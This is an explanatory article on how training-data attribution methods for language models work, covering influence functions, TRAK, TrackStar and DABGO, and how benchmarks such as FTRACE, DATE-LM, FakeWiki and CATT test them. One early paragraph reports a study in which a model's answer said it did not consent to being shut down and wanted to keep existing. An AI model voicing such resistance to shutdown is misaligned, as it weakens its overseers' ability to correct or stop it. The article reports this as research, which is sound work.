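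Combining the tables gives a set of directions and a rough curvature for each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but remeasures the curvatures from the data. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measurement. Grosse and colleagues found the results about as accurate as those of the older procedure and much faster to compute. However, they judged accuracy against the small adjustment to the finished model and did not establish how well that adjustment reflects training itself.

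Researchers used this tool to study what kinds of text influence a language model. One query was an AI assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. In larger models, passages in one language also had more influence on output in another.

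Influence was typically spread over many passages rather than a few. If that is also true for the Marrow Bridge, the explanation "I learned it from the encyclopedia article" would leave out most of what made 1931 a likely answer, even if the article contributed.

Word order mattered more than expected. Passages had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A page that reads "In 1931, the city opened the Marrow Bridge" might therefore have almost no estimated influence on the completion of "The Marrow Bridge opened in", although it states the date. BM25 ignores word order, so it would easily find the page.

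The study covered only some of the parameters in each layer and only the first, general stage of training, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the training text. They warn that they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they found. A search like this could easily leave out the encyclopedia article.

### Compressing the gradients

Grosse and colleagues' method must recompute the training gradients for new queries, because full gradients are too large to store for every document. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses random projection to make the gradients small enough to store. It multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, which reduces billions of entries to a few thousand, each a random mixture of all the original entries. The dot product of two compressed gradients approximates that of the full gradients, and the approximation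 generally improves as the number of compressed entries grows.

In the notation of Yu and colleagues, slightly rearranged, the TRAK score is

TRAK(d, q) = (1 − p̄) φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(d)

Here φ(d) and φ(q) are the compressed gradients of the document and the query, and Φ is a table whose rows are the documents' compressed gradients. ΦᵀΦ records which entries tend to be large together and replaces the Hessian. λI is the damping term.

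TRAK takes gradients of the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], instead of the loss. Chang and colleagues explain that the ideal quantity changes as linearly as possible with the model's parameters. TRAK then multiplies by 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average probability the model gives to the document's tokens, to roughly convert the result back into an effect on the loss. Using an average is risky because these probabilities can vary widely within a document. In Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing tests, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.122 to 0.001 when the factor was applied once per document, as in TRAK, instead of once per token.

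The table of random numbers can itself become too large. Suppose a layer's weights form a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, with about 16.8 million entries. Compressing its gradient to 4,096 numbers with a single table would take about 69 billion random numbers. LoGra, by Choe and colleagues (2024), keeps the gradient as a grid and compresses its rows and columns separately. Two tables of 64 × 4,096 random numbers reduce the grid to 64 × 64, which is also 4,096 numbers. LoGra then corrects for curvature within each layer. Chang and colleagues note that LoGra's compression is equivalent to one that Garima and colleagues described in 2020.

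### How TrackStar combines these corrections

TrackStar is the method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts through 365 million passages. It processes every training passage and every query in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for almost all of the model's parameters. For a passage, every token counts toward the loss, but for a query only the answer does.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter. The optimizer, the software that sets the size of each training step, already keeps an estimate of this, so TrackStar reuses it.
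3. Compress the rows and columns separately, as in LoGra, to a total of 65,536 numbers.
4. Correct for curvature with a mixed Hessian.
5. Rescale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two results, which is their cosine similarity because both have length 1.

The mixed Hessian deals with a difficulty specific to fact tracing. If all the queries have the form "X opened in", they have a large part of their gradients in common, namely the part that makes any year more likely after those words. A page about the opening of some other bridge would match that part and could rank above the pages about the Marrow Bridge. Chang and colleagues therefore combine two matrices:

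R = w R_query + (1 − w) R_train

R_train describes how the gradients of the training passages vary together, and R_query does the same for the queries. Directions that many queries share have large values in R_query, so the correction shrinks them. For the full corpus, Chang and colleagues set w to 0.99 so that the correction would mainly affect about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions, the ones most typical of the queries as a group. An open-source implementation, Bergson's *Trackstar*, also uses 1,000 by default.

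TrackStar applies half of the correction to the passage and half to the query. In the two-parameter example, this means dividing the first entry of each gradient by 2, instead of dividing it by 4 in only the query or only the passage. The query becomes (0.5, 2), document A becomes (2, 0) and document B is still (0, 1.5). The dot products are again 1 and 3. Rescaling each gradient to length 1 then gives scores of 0.24 for A and 0.97 for B.

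Rescaling keeps long passages with large gradients from ranking high for every query, but it also removes the size of each gradient from the score. A third document with the gradient (0, 0.15) would also score 0.97, even though a training step on it would lower the query loss only a tenth as much as a step on B. A TrackStar score can therefore rank the encyclopedia article against other pages, but it doesn't estimate how much the article raised the probability of 1931.

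Whether each correction helps depends on the data. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, a blog post, tests them on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, checking whether a training image of the same digit scores higher than one of a different digit. When the images had large irrelevant features added to them, step 2 raised the success rate from 72.8% to 95.4%. On the original images, it lowered the rate from 100% to 95.4%. Correcting the compressed gradients with R_train also lowered the rate, from 71.9% to 64.1%, perhaps because the correction shrinks useful directions that images of the same digit share. The experiment is only an illustration, but it shows that a more elaborate formula doesn't always give a better ranking. On language models, TrackStar's top passages did raise the probability of the answer more than BM25's.

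### Training the model on its own answer

The influence function gives the same value if the document and the model's answer are swapped. Training on the document should therefore affect the loss on the answer about as much as training on the answer affects the loss on the document, at least for small steps. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the finished model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then computes the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the difference.

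For a single small step of size a, the difference in a document's loss is approximately

L(d, θ₊) − L(d, θ₋) ≈ 2a ∇L(d) · F⁻¹∇L(q)

where θ₊ are the parameters of the copy that finds the output less likely and θ₋ those of the copy that finds it more likely. F is a simple stand-in for the Hessian with one value per parameter. If F has the values 4 and 1 in the two-parameter example, document A gets a difference of 2a and document B gets 6a, the same ratio of 1 to 3 as before. DABGO never has to compute this product, because it measures the losses directly. It therefore needs no gradients for individual passages when it ranks them.

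However, DABGO takes the absolute value of the difference, which discards the sign. A page that dates the Marrow Bridge to 1934 could score as high as one that dates it to 1931, because training on "1931" may raise the loss on the first page as much as it lowers the loss on the second. Berdoz and colleagues consider this appropriate for open-ended text, where influence can go in either direction, but someone checking a source statement would want to keep the sign.

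They tested DABGO on two small models they had trained, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts. For each output, they trained the model for one step on the passages each method ranked highest and measured how much the output's probability changed, again in either direction. With the top ten passages from Wikipedia, the average change was 77.7% for DABGO, 57.0% for BM25 and 8.9% for TrackStar without its mixed Hessian. Random passages gave 8.8%. With only the top passage, BM25 did better, with 159.1% against DABGO's 133.8%. The Wikipedia averages come from just 25 outputs. TrackStar also did much worse relative to BM25 than in Chang and colleagues' tests, so the ranking depends on the setup.

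### Why well-learned facts leave small gradients

All the methods that start from the gradient of the usual loss are vulnerable to saturation. The factor of 1 − p behind it follows from the formula for the loss. Let L = −log p be the usual loss, also called cross-entropy, and let M = −log[p/(1 − p)] be the negative log-odds. Their derivatives with respect to p are

dL/dp = −1/p

dM/dp = −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/[p(1 − p)]

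so dL/dp = (1 − p) dM/dp. Both quantities depend on the parameters only through p. By the chain rule, each gradient is the derivative above times ∇p, and therefore

∇L = (1 − p)∇M

At p = 0.99, the loss gradient is only 1% as long as the log-odds gradient. Yu and colleagues also show that the log-odds gradient does not shrink this way as the model becomes more confident. Measured at the model's output scores, before the model turns them into probabilities, its length is always between 1 and √2.

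Saturation in the training documents harms the ranking, whereas saturation in the query only shrinks every document's score by the same factor. Suppose the finished model, reading the encyclopedia article, gives "1931" a probability of 0.99 and the engineer's surname a probability of 0.1. Each word's log-odds gradient is multiplied by 1 − p, which is 0.01 for the date and 0.9 for the surname, so the surname gets ninety times as much weight. The article's gradient then mostly reflects words that have nothing to do with the date. Rescaling the gradient to length 1 doesn't help, since it enlarges both parts equally.

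Yu and colleagues observed this with a document that teaches an invented rule for sorting objects. With the usual loss, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly object names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 for a question about that rule. Switching to negative log-odds gave more weight to the words that state where the objects go, and the document rose to 12th.

An article's gradient can be small in the finished model whether the article had little influence or a lot. The article may have come last in training and changed little, or it may have come first and raised the probability of 1931 from 0.02 to 0.6 before the forty other pages raised it further. The final parameters look much the same in both cases. TracIn can partly distinguish between them if developers recorded when training used the article and saved a checkpoint early enough that the gradient for the date was still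 large.

Replacing the query loss with negative log-odds makes it easier to find documents that state a well-learned fact, but the scores no longer estimate how much the query loss would change. If the article rises to the top of the ranking after this switch, it becomes a much better candidate for the source of the date, but the size of its contribution is still unknown.

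## Testing the methods on facts of known origin

Influence methods can disagree widely about the same documents, and for an ordinary fact like the Marrow Bridge's opening date, nobody knows which documents the model learned it from. Researchers can instead test the methods on facts they add themselves, either invented or real but unknown to the model. They usually add these facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. If the model can state a fact only after fine-tuning, the added documents that state it are its known sources, and a good attribution method should rank them above the rest of the fine-tuning data.

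In some tests of this kind, BM25, which doesn't use the model, beats every influence method, and in others it loses badly. Much of this conflict comes from differences in how closely the questions resemble the documents that count as correct.

### Real facts and numbered entities in FTRACE

Akyürek and colleagues built an early benchmark, FTRACE, in 2022. One part uses real facts from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts with labels for the facts in each sentence. They blanked out the subject or object of each fact and fine-tuned mT5-base, a model with 580 million parameters, to predict the missing words. Their questions state the same facts in simple template sentences, such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ...", where the answer is the piano.

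The model's original training text included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have learned many of these facts before fine-tuning. The main comparison therefore covers only questions that the model learned to answer during fine-tuning, meaning that the correct answer was not among its top three predictions before fine-tuning and ranked first afterward. These questions may still include facts the model had partly learned earlier. If the correct answer had ranked fourth, for example, fine-tuning may have only slightly strengthened what the model had already learned.

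Scoring all 1.56 million training examples with gradients would have taken too long, so for each question the researchers scored only the known sources, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. Leaving out examples that aren't sources can only improve the rank of the first correct source, so a method's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) here is an upper limit on its MRR on the full data. BM25's MRR is exact, because the set contains all its top results. Any method that scores below BM25 here would therefore also score below it on the full data.

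The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100. The "same answer" baseline treats every training example with the correct answer as a source.

| Method | Real facts: MRR | Real facts: Recall@10 | Synthetic facts: MRR | Synthetic facts: share of top 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 14.5 | 10.3 | 36.5 | 30.4 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 60.9 | 87.7 | 52.0 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 56.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
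| Embeddings | 64.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 58.5 | 61.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |

On real facts, BM25 had the highest MRR by a clear margin, and only the combined method matched its recall. The comparison favored the other methods, because Akyürek and colleagues tuned them extensively but left BM25 at its default settings.

An example about the composer Kenneth Leighton suggests what went wrong. BM25's top three results were versions of one sentence about a piano piece by Leighton, and that sentence supports the answer. TracIn's top three were about a school called Leighton Park, a priest named Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road. These results also look like word matching, but less accurate than BM25's.

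Unexpectedly, TracIn gave worse rankings with checkpoints from the stage of training in which the model learned the fact. The figures above come from checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, when the model learned these facts. With checkpoints from the original pretraining, before the model could answer the questions, TracIn's MRR rose from 48.6 to 62.4. For facts that the model had learned during pretraining, fine-tuning checkpoints did better, with an MRR of 64.2 against 54.5 for pretraining checkpoints. Saturation may explain part of this, but the result makes it harder to interpret a TracIn score as a record of how the model learned something.

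The synthetic part of FTRACE was meant to be fairer to influence methods. Its facts relate 5,000 invented, numbered entities. Each entity's name has four forms, for example "entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV" and "IV-entity", and each relation has two wordings. BM25 split the text at spaces, so it treated "entity-3300" and "entity-MMMCCC" as unrelated words. Each fact had 62 sources on average, and some would use the same form as the question, which probably explains why BM25's MRR was still high. But only about half of its top ten results were correct, while nearly all of TracIn's were.

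So the order reversed on synthetic facts. It is hard to tell why from these two datasets alone, because the synthetic facts differ from the real ones in two ways. They share less wording with the questions, and the model can't have learned anything about them beforehand.

### Swapped answers in DATE-LM

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that BM25 looks so good because the labeled sources in earlier benchmarks share wording with the questions, so a simple search can find them without detecting anything about the model. When they reran a small version of FTRACE's test on real facts with three newer models, BM25 found 78% to 87% of the known sources in its top 50 results, while the best gradient method for each model found 17% to 26%.

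To create false facts for their own test, they chose 20 entities that are the answers to simple factual prompts and replaced half of each entity's occurrences with another entity, such as Microsoft with Google. One of their training examples completes the prompt "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" with "Canada", though the cheese is Italian. They mixed these examples with correct ones and with 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473, and fine-tuned the three models on them. They then asked the models new questions and kept those that a model answered with the swapped entity in all five runs. For example, when asked where Pietro Ferrero died, a model answered Canada instead of Italy.

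The table gives Recall@50, the share of known sources in the top 50 results, followed by MRR. Representation similarity compares the model's internal representations of the two texts and uses no gradients. Gradient cosine is the dot product after rescaling each gradient to length 1. LESS is a related method developed for selecting training data.

| Method | Recall: Pythia 1B | Recall: Llama 3.2 1B | Recall: Llama 3.1 8B | MRR: Pythia 1B | MRR: Llama 3.2 1B | MRR: Llama 3.1 8B |
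|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run | 0.766 | 0.881 | not run |

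On the largest model, the plain dot product did much worse than BM25 on both measures, so the table doesn't quite support Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the search baselines. Representation similarity came within a fraction of a point of gradient cosine on that model, so it isn't obvious that gradients were needed. The clearest result is that rescaling helps. It raised recall from 0.226 to 0.626 on the largest model, and when Akyürek and colleagues left rescaling out in FTRACE, TracIn's MRR with pretraining checkpoints fell by 33 points.

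Some of these figures are also based on very few questions. Judging by the size of the training set, there were about 275 new questions. Pythia gave the swapped answer to only 9.1% of them, so its columns reflect about 25 questions at most. The largest model gave the swapped answer to 43.6%.

A more basic difficulty is that the test counts a sentence as a source even if it doesn't support the claim. The sentence about the cheese doesn't mention Pietro Ferrero, but it may well have influenced the answer that he died in Canada by teaching the model to write "Canada" where "Italy" belongs. DATE-LM removes much of the shared wording by removing the shared fact. It is a reasonable test of whether a method can find examples that caused a general error, but a user checking whether a model learned a date from an encyclopedia article has a different problem, because the article states the date.

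### Look-alike articles and reworded questions in FakeWiki

Li and colleagues kept sources that state the fact and made the search harder in other ways. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, consists of the 3,537 fabricated articles mentioned earlier and several variants of each. Three language models wrote the articles, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and titles that seemed to refer to something real. They then trained nine existing models for three passes over the text and asked five short questions about each article.

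Some variants support the same answers as the original article, either by paraphrasing it or by putting the relevant facts into a new context. The benchmark also includes "anti-documents", which keep the topic, the name, the style and much of the wording but omit or change the facts needed to answer the questions. An anti-document for the Marrow Bridge would be an article about the bridge with its opening date removed or changed. Embedding search is likely to rank such a page highly, for the same reason it would confuse 1931 with 1934.

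The researchers also disguised the questions. They replaced words with unrelated ones and supplied a key, wrapped the question in a role-play, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or asked it indirectly. Recall@10 here is the share of questions for which at least one supporting variant appears in the top ten, in percent:

| Question | Best search baseline | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
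| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The first column favors the baselines. Li and colleagues tested eleven and used the best one for each model and type of question, a choice no user could make without already knowing the sources. Rewording could change which baseline was best. On Qwen3-8B, one of the nine models, adding the plain question to the answer in an embedding search raised the result from 30.8% to 43.1%. With words replaced, adding the question lowered the result from 43.0% to 16.6%.

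SteerFuse needs no training. It compares the answer with the model's internal state as the model reads each document, and combines the result with an embedding search. The combination scored only 2.0 points higher on average than the better of its two parts.

The trained ranker learns from examples. It is a small neural network that turns an answer and a document into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. Training minimizes

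−log[exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + Σ exp(s₋))]

where s₊ is the score of a true source and the sum runs over the scores s₋ of wrong documents, including anti-documents. Suppose the Marrow Bridge article scores 2, its anti-document 1.5 and an unrelated page 0. The fraction is then 7.39/(7.39 + 4.48 + 1) = 0.57 and the loss is 0.56. If training lowers the anti-document's score to 0, the loss falls to 0.24. The network therefore has to pick up on whatever distinguishes a page that answers the question from one that merely looks like it.

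Li and colleagues trained the ranker on questions about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. It beat the best baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. But training the ranker required thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for an ordinary pretraining corpus. The test articles also came from the same process as the training articles, so it is unclear whether the ranker would work on real encyclopedia pages.

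The baselines included neither gradient methods nor BM25, so the FakeWiki results don't show which works better. MinHash was the only baseline that counts shared words, and its recall was 0.1% or less on the two models for which the main results list every method. But MinHash estimates the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common, which is close to zero for a brief answer and a whole article, even if the article is the source. BM25 can rank an article highly because it shares a few rare words with the answer, so it might have done far better.

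### One change at a time in CATT

FTRACE, DATE-LM and FakeWiki differ in their models, questions, sources and distractors, so their conflicting results are hard to explain. Yu and colleagues designed CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, to change one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about invented facts.

One kind of fact is a made-up function that returns the same value for every whole number. Each document explains one function in about 110 to 170 words, written as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or one of five other genres. The questions have the form "The output of f(67) is", and the researchers kept both that wording and the numbers used in the questions out of the documents. In a harder version, they added one distractor for each document. A distractor copies the form of the question and gives the correct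 value, but for a different function.

The other kind is a rule for sorting objects. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to a queue called Birch and all other suitcases go to one called Cedar, whatever their other properties. The questions use a new word for the object, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties.

The main experiments used 50 facts, each with up to 50 documents. For each question about a fact with N documents, the table gives the share of those N documents that a method ranks in its top N. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

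| Method, on functions | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
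| BM25, with distractors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

With one document per function, TRAK found the source for nearly nine in ten questions, but with 50 it found only 7% of the sources. EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45%. These drops matter for the Marrow Bridge because its date appears in 41 documents. Much of TRAK's drop comes from compressing the gradients too heavily. With about 32 times as many numbers per gradient, its recall fell only to 51%.

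The experiment also didn't isolate repetition completely. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model read each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50. With 50, each document therefore taught the model less, both because other documents stated the same fact and because the model read each one less often. The number of facts made less difference to the results.

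Distractors hurt influence methods even more. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero at every N in both versions. BM25 held up because every source contains the name of the function in the question and no distractor does. On the sorting rules, where documents and questions use the same words for the properties, BM25 scored perfectly. No influence method using its usual scoring exceeded 0.32 at any N.

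### How averaging hides the evidence

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in the scores of individual tokens. The influence of a document with T tokens is the average

score(d, q) = (1/T) Σ τₜ

where τₜ is the contribution of token t, that is, the dot product of the query gradient with the part of the document's gradient that comes from that token, after correcting for curvature. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact. The rest add noise, which can outweigh them. Yu and colleagues call this dilution.

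Suppose the encyclopedia article has 240 tokens. Five tokens around the date score 4 each, and the other 235 average −0.05. The article's average score is (20 − 11.75)/240 = 0.034. A page of the same length about the Tarn Bridge, with no relevant tokens but an average of 0.05, ranks higher. Now suppose the score is the average of only the ten highest-scoring tokens. If the article's next five tokens and the Tarn Bridge page's top ten all score 0.5, the article gets (5 × 4 + 5 × 0.5)/10 = 2.25 and the Tarn Bridge page gets 0.5.

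Averaging over all tokens also favors short documents. A 12-token distractor with one token scoring 1 and the rest 0 would average 0.083, more than either page. CATT's distractors are about 12 tokens long, while its other documents have about 250, and this difference accounts for a good part of the drop in recall they cause. When Yu and colleagues added up the token scores instead of averaging them, using log-odds gradients in both cases, recall with distractors rose from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC and from 0.05 to 0.85 for the plain dot product.

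TRAK has an additional problem with distractors because it weights each document by 1 − p̄. The model had memorized the true sources, so their weight was below 0.01, but it predicted the distractors less well, and theirs was between 0.17 and 0.20. Each distractor thus got roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight as a true source, and a distractor ranked first for every question.

The fix is to switch to negative log-odds, which keeps a confidently predicted token from losing its gradient, and to average only the top-scoring tokens, usually ten. In one model with distractors and 50 documents per function, the plain dot product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

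Both changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all three tests. The table compares the best influence method with its usual score, EK-FAC with both changes, and BM25, with results averaged over the number of documents per fact.

| Test | Best influence method, usual score | EK-FAC with both changes | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
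| Functions with distractors | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Sorting rules | 0.19 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Most of EK-FAC's improvement came from selecting tokens, which raised its average recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.87 with the usual loss. The other methods stayed at 0.22 or below until the loss changed too. Dilution alone therefore doesn't explain most of the failures, and saturation matters at least as much.

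TrackStar gained the least, and with distractors its recall was still only 0.13 after both changes. This may understate how well TrackStar works, because Yu and colleagues left out the part of its curvature correction that discounts what all the queries have in common, which is exactly what the distractors copy. They also computed gradients only for the small set of parameters they had added for fine-tuning, leaving out the embeddings of the new function names and values. That may have worsened every influence method's results on the functions, since TracIn did best on FTRACE with the embedding layer.

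Selecting tokens also requires choosing how many to keep. Yu and colleagues found that a range of small numbers worked, but the best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions. A real corpus has no known sources to use in choosing this number. In a retraining test on FTRACE's real facts, switching the loss to log-odds again helped, while keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference. Changing the loss therefore seems safer to carry over to other data than selecting tokens.

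### When a search for shared words is enough

BM25 does best when a question contains a rare name and the sources spell it the same way. That is true of FTRACE's real facts and even more of CATT's functions, whose names occur only in the documents about them. The Marrow Bridge is similar, because almost any page that gives its opening date will name the bridge. BM25 should therefore find most of the 41 documents, and a poor result from an influence method would not be a reason to doubt those documents.

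BM25's accuracy drops when the same thing has several names, as with the numbered entities. It also does poorly when the relevant training examples share only an answer with the question, as in DATE-LM. If the model had picked up 1931 from examples about dozens of other bridges that opened that year, searching for "Marrow Bridge" would miss those examples.

Shared wording is therefore a good explanation of BM25's success, but not a reason to dismiss it, because real documents about a fact usually share words with questions about it. A benchmark that removes the overlap measures how methods perform without it, not how they would perform on a typical question. But BM25 does well on these benchmarks because the answer key usually lists the documents that state the fact, and a method can find those without any evidence of what the model learned from them.

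### From fine-tuned facts to pretrained ones

The model would have been trained on the encyclopedia article during pretraining, among hundreds of millions of other documents, whereas planted facts are added at the end of training in a small dataset. The main experiments in CATT ranked at most 5,000 documents, and DATE-LM's main test ranked 5,473. A method that ranks one in every thousand irrelevant documents above the true source would do well on either, but in a corpus of 365 million passages it would rank 365,000 of them above the article.

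Planted facts are probably also easier to trace because the model learned them recently. Most influence methods use the gradients of the finished model, whose parameters are still close to what they were when it learned a planted fact. When a model learns a fact in pretraining, it may then go through much more training that changes how it represents the fact.

Repetition could make these tests harder. Some of CATT's models read each document 200 times, far more often than is usual in pretraining, and memorized text has very small gradients. The fine-tuning also damaged the models. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 49.5% to 33.9% in the mildest case that Yu and colleagues measured and to 19.7% in the worst. FakeWiki uses only three passes over ordinary-looking articles, which is closer to pretraining, but it has no results for influence methods.

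Akyürek and colleagues directly compared facts that the model had learned in pretraining with facts that it had not, and BM25 had the highest MRR on both. But the facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many known sources on average, presumably because models learn frequently mentioned facts first. The researchers concluded that it is difficult to change the point at which a model learns a fact without changing other things too.

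Planted facts are therefore good for finding faults in a method. For example, TRAK gives distractors too much weight because of its formula, so the same fault could affect any corpus with short, poorly learned documents. The scores are much less useful for predicting how well a method will work on other claims. Neither EK-FAC's perfect recall on functions nor its failure on the sorting rules shows how many of the 41 documents about the Marrow Bridge it would find.

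## Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

BM25 retrieves documents that state a fact, but a user who asks where a model learned the Marrow Bridge's opening date wants the documents that influenced the model's answer. Chang and colleagues compared the two sets across a model's complete pretraining data and found that they often differ, so a text search alone may not find the documents the user wants. The reason they differ is less clear.

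### Scoring support and influence separately

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages, or about 160 billion tokens. The queries were 5,415 facts from TREx, each written as a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" followed by the correct answer. The number of C4 passages that mention both names in a fact ranges from fewer than ten to hundreds of thousands. The model got about 71% of the facts right, but the researchers traced the correct answer for all of them.

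Each method retrieved ten passages per fact. To measure support, an entailment model processed the passages three sentences at a time and classified whether they stated the fact. A manual check found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Slightly more than half of these errors involved passages that imply the fact without strictly entailing it.

To measure influence, Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch test:

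1. Record the probability that the finished model gives to the correct answer.
2. Train the model for one more step on one retrieved passage, with the settings used in pretraining.
3. Record the probability again and take the difference.
4. Return to the finished model and repeat with the next passage.

The tail-patch score is the average change in the answer's probability after a training step on a passage, taken over the ten passages and all the queries. Suppose the finished model gives "1931" a probability of 0.60. If a step on the encyclopedia article raises it to 0.63 and a step on the list of bridges raises it to 0.61, the changes are 3 and 1 percentage points, for an average of 2.

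In the table, Recall@10 is the share of facts supported by at least one of the ten passages. Gecko is an embedding model.

| Method | Tail-patch score (points) | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +2.11 | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| Gradient cosine | +1.95 | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| BM25 | +0.83 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | +0.54 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product | +0.04 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

TrackStar, which compares corrected and compressed gradients, was much worse than BM25 at finding passages that state the fact. But a training step on a passage TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much as a step on a passage BM25 found.

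### Labeled sentences that move the model less

Perhaps BM25's passages had little effect because some of them didn't support the fact. Chang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, where TREx labels the sentences that state each fact, an average of 2.5 per fact. This let them apply the tail-patch test to the labeled sentences without using a search method to find them.

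| Sentences | MRR | Tail-patch score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as supporting | – | +0.52 |
| Retrieved by BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Retrieved by Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| Retrieved by TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Retrieved by TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 |

Even the sentences labeled as supporting the answer raised its probability much less than the results TrackStar returned, although half of the time none of TrackStar's top ten had that label. The labels were generated automatically and contain some errors, but probably not enough to explain this result.

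The scoring in this table puts BM25 at a slight disadvantage because there are only 2.5 supporting sentences per fact, so most of its top ten results can't support the fact, however good the search is. When only the first result counts, BM25 scores +0.81, still well below TrackStar's +1.90. The methods' ranking also stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompts.

The model was trained on C4, not on this set of sentences, though C4 may contain some of the same text. The smaller test therefore measures how the sentences would affect the model now, not how they affected it during training.

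TRAK's result shows that small tests can overstate how well a method works. When Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distractors per query, as earlier studies had, its MRR was 0.401. Among all 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001. They attribute this mostly to TRAK correcting for confidence once per document and not rescaling gradients.

### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues found that many of the passages TrackStar selected from C4 were related to the fact being traced but didn't state it. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, almost 40% of the top ten passages supported the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Overall, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer.

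Some of these passages seem to teach the model what kind of answer to give. For the prompt asking whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after a settler called Robert Gerlaw. The passage doesn't mention Disney, but it gives an example of a place named after a person. For the prompt asking which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra is from, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

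Other passages match part of a name. When the model answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the second most influential passage was a comment thanking someone for a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in the title. For the claim that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the most influential passage was a family record of a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849. A model that had learned nothing about either man could still guess correctly from his name.

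Some passages suggest the answer only through an extra inference. For example, the top passage for a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema states that he was born in Amsterdam. This makes Dutch very likely but doesn't entail it, so the passage doesn't count as support.

A smaller number of passages were irrelevant. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top result was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. TrackStar and the other gradient methods also tended to retrieve long or repetitive passages, possibly because many slightly relevant words can add up to a high score.

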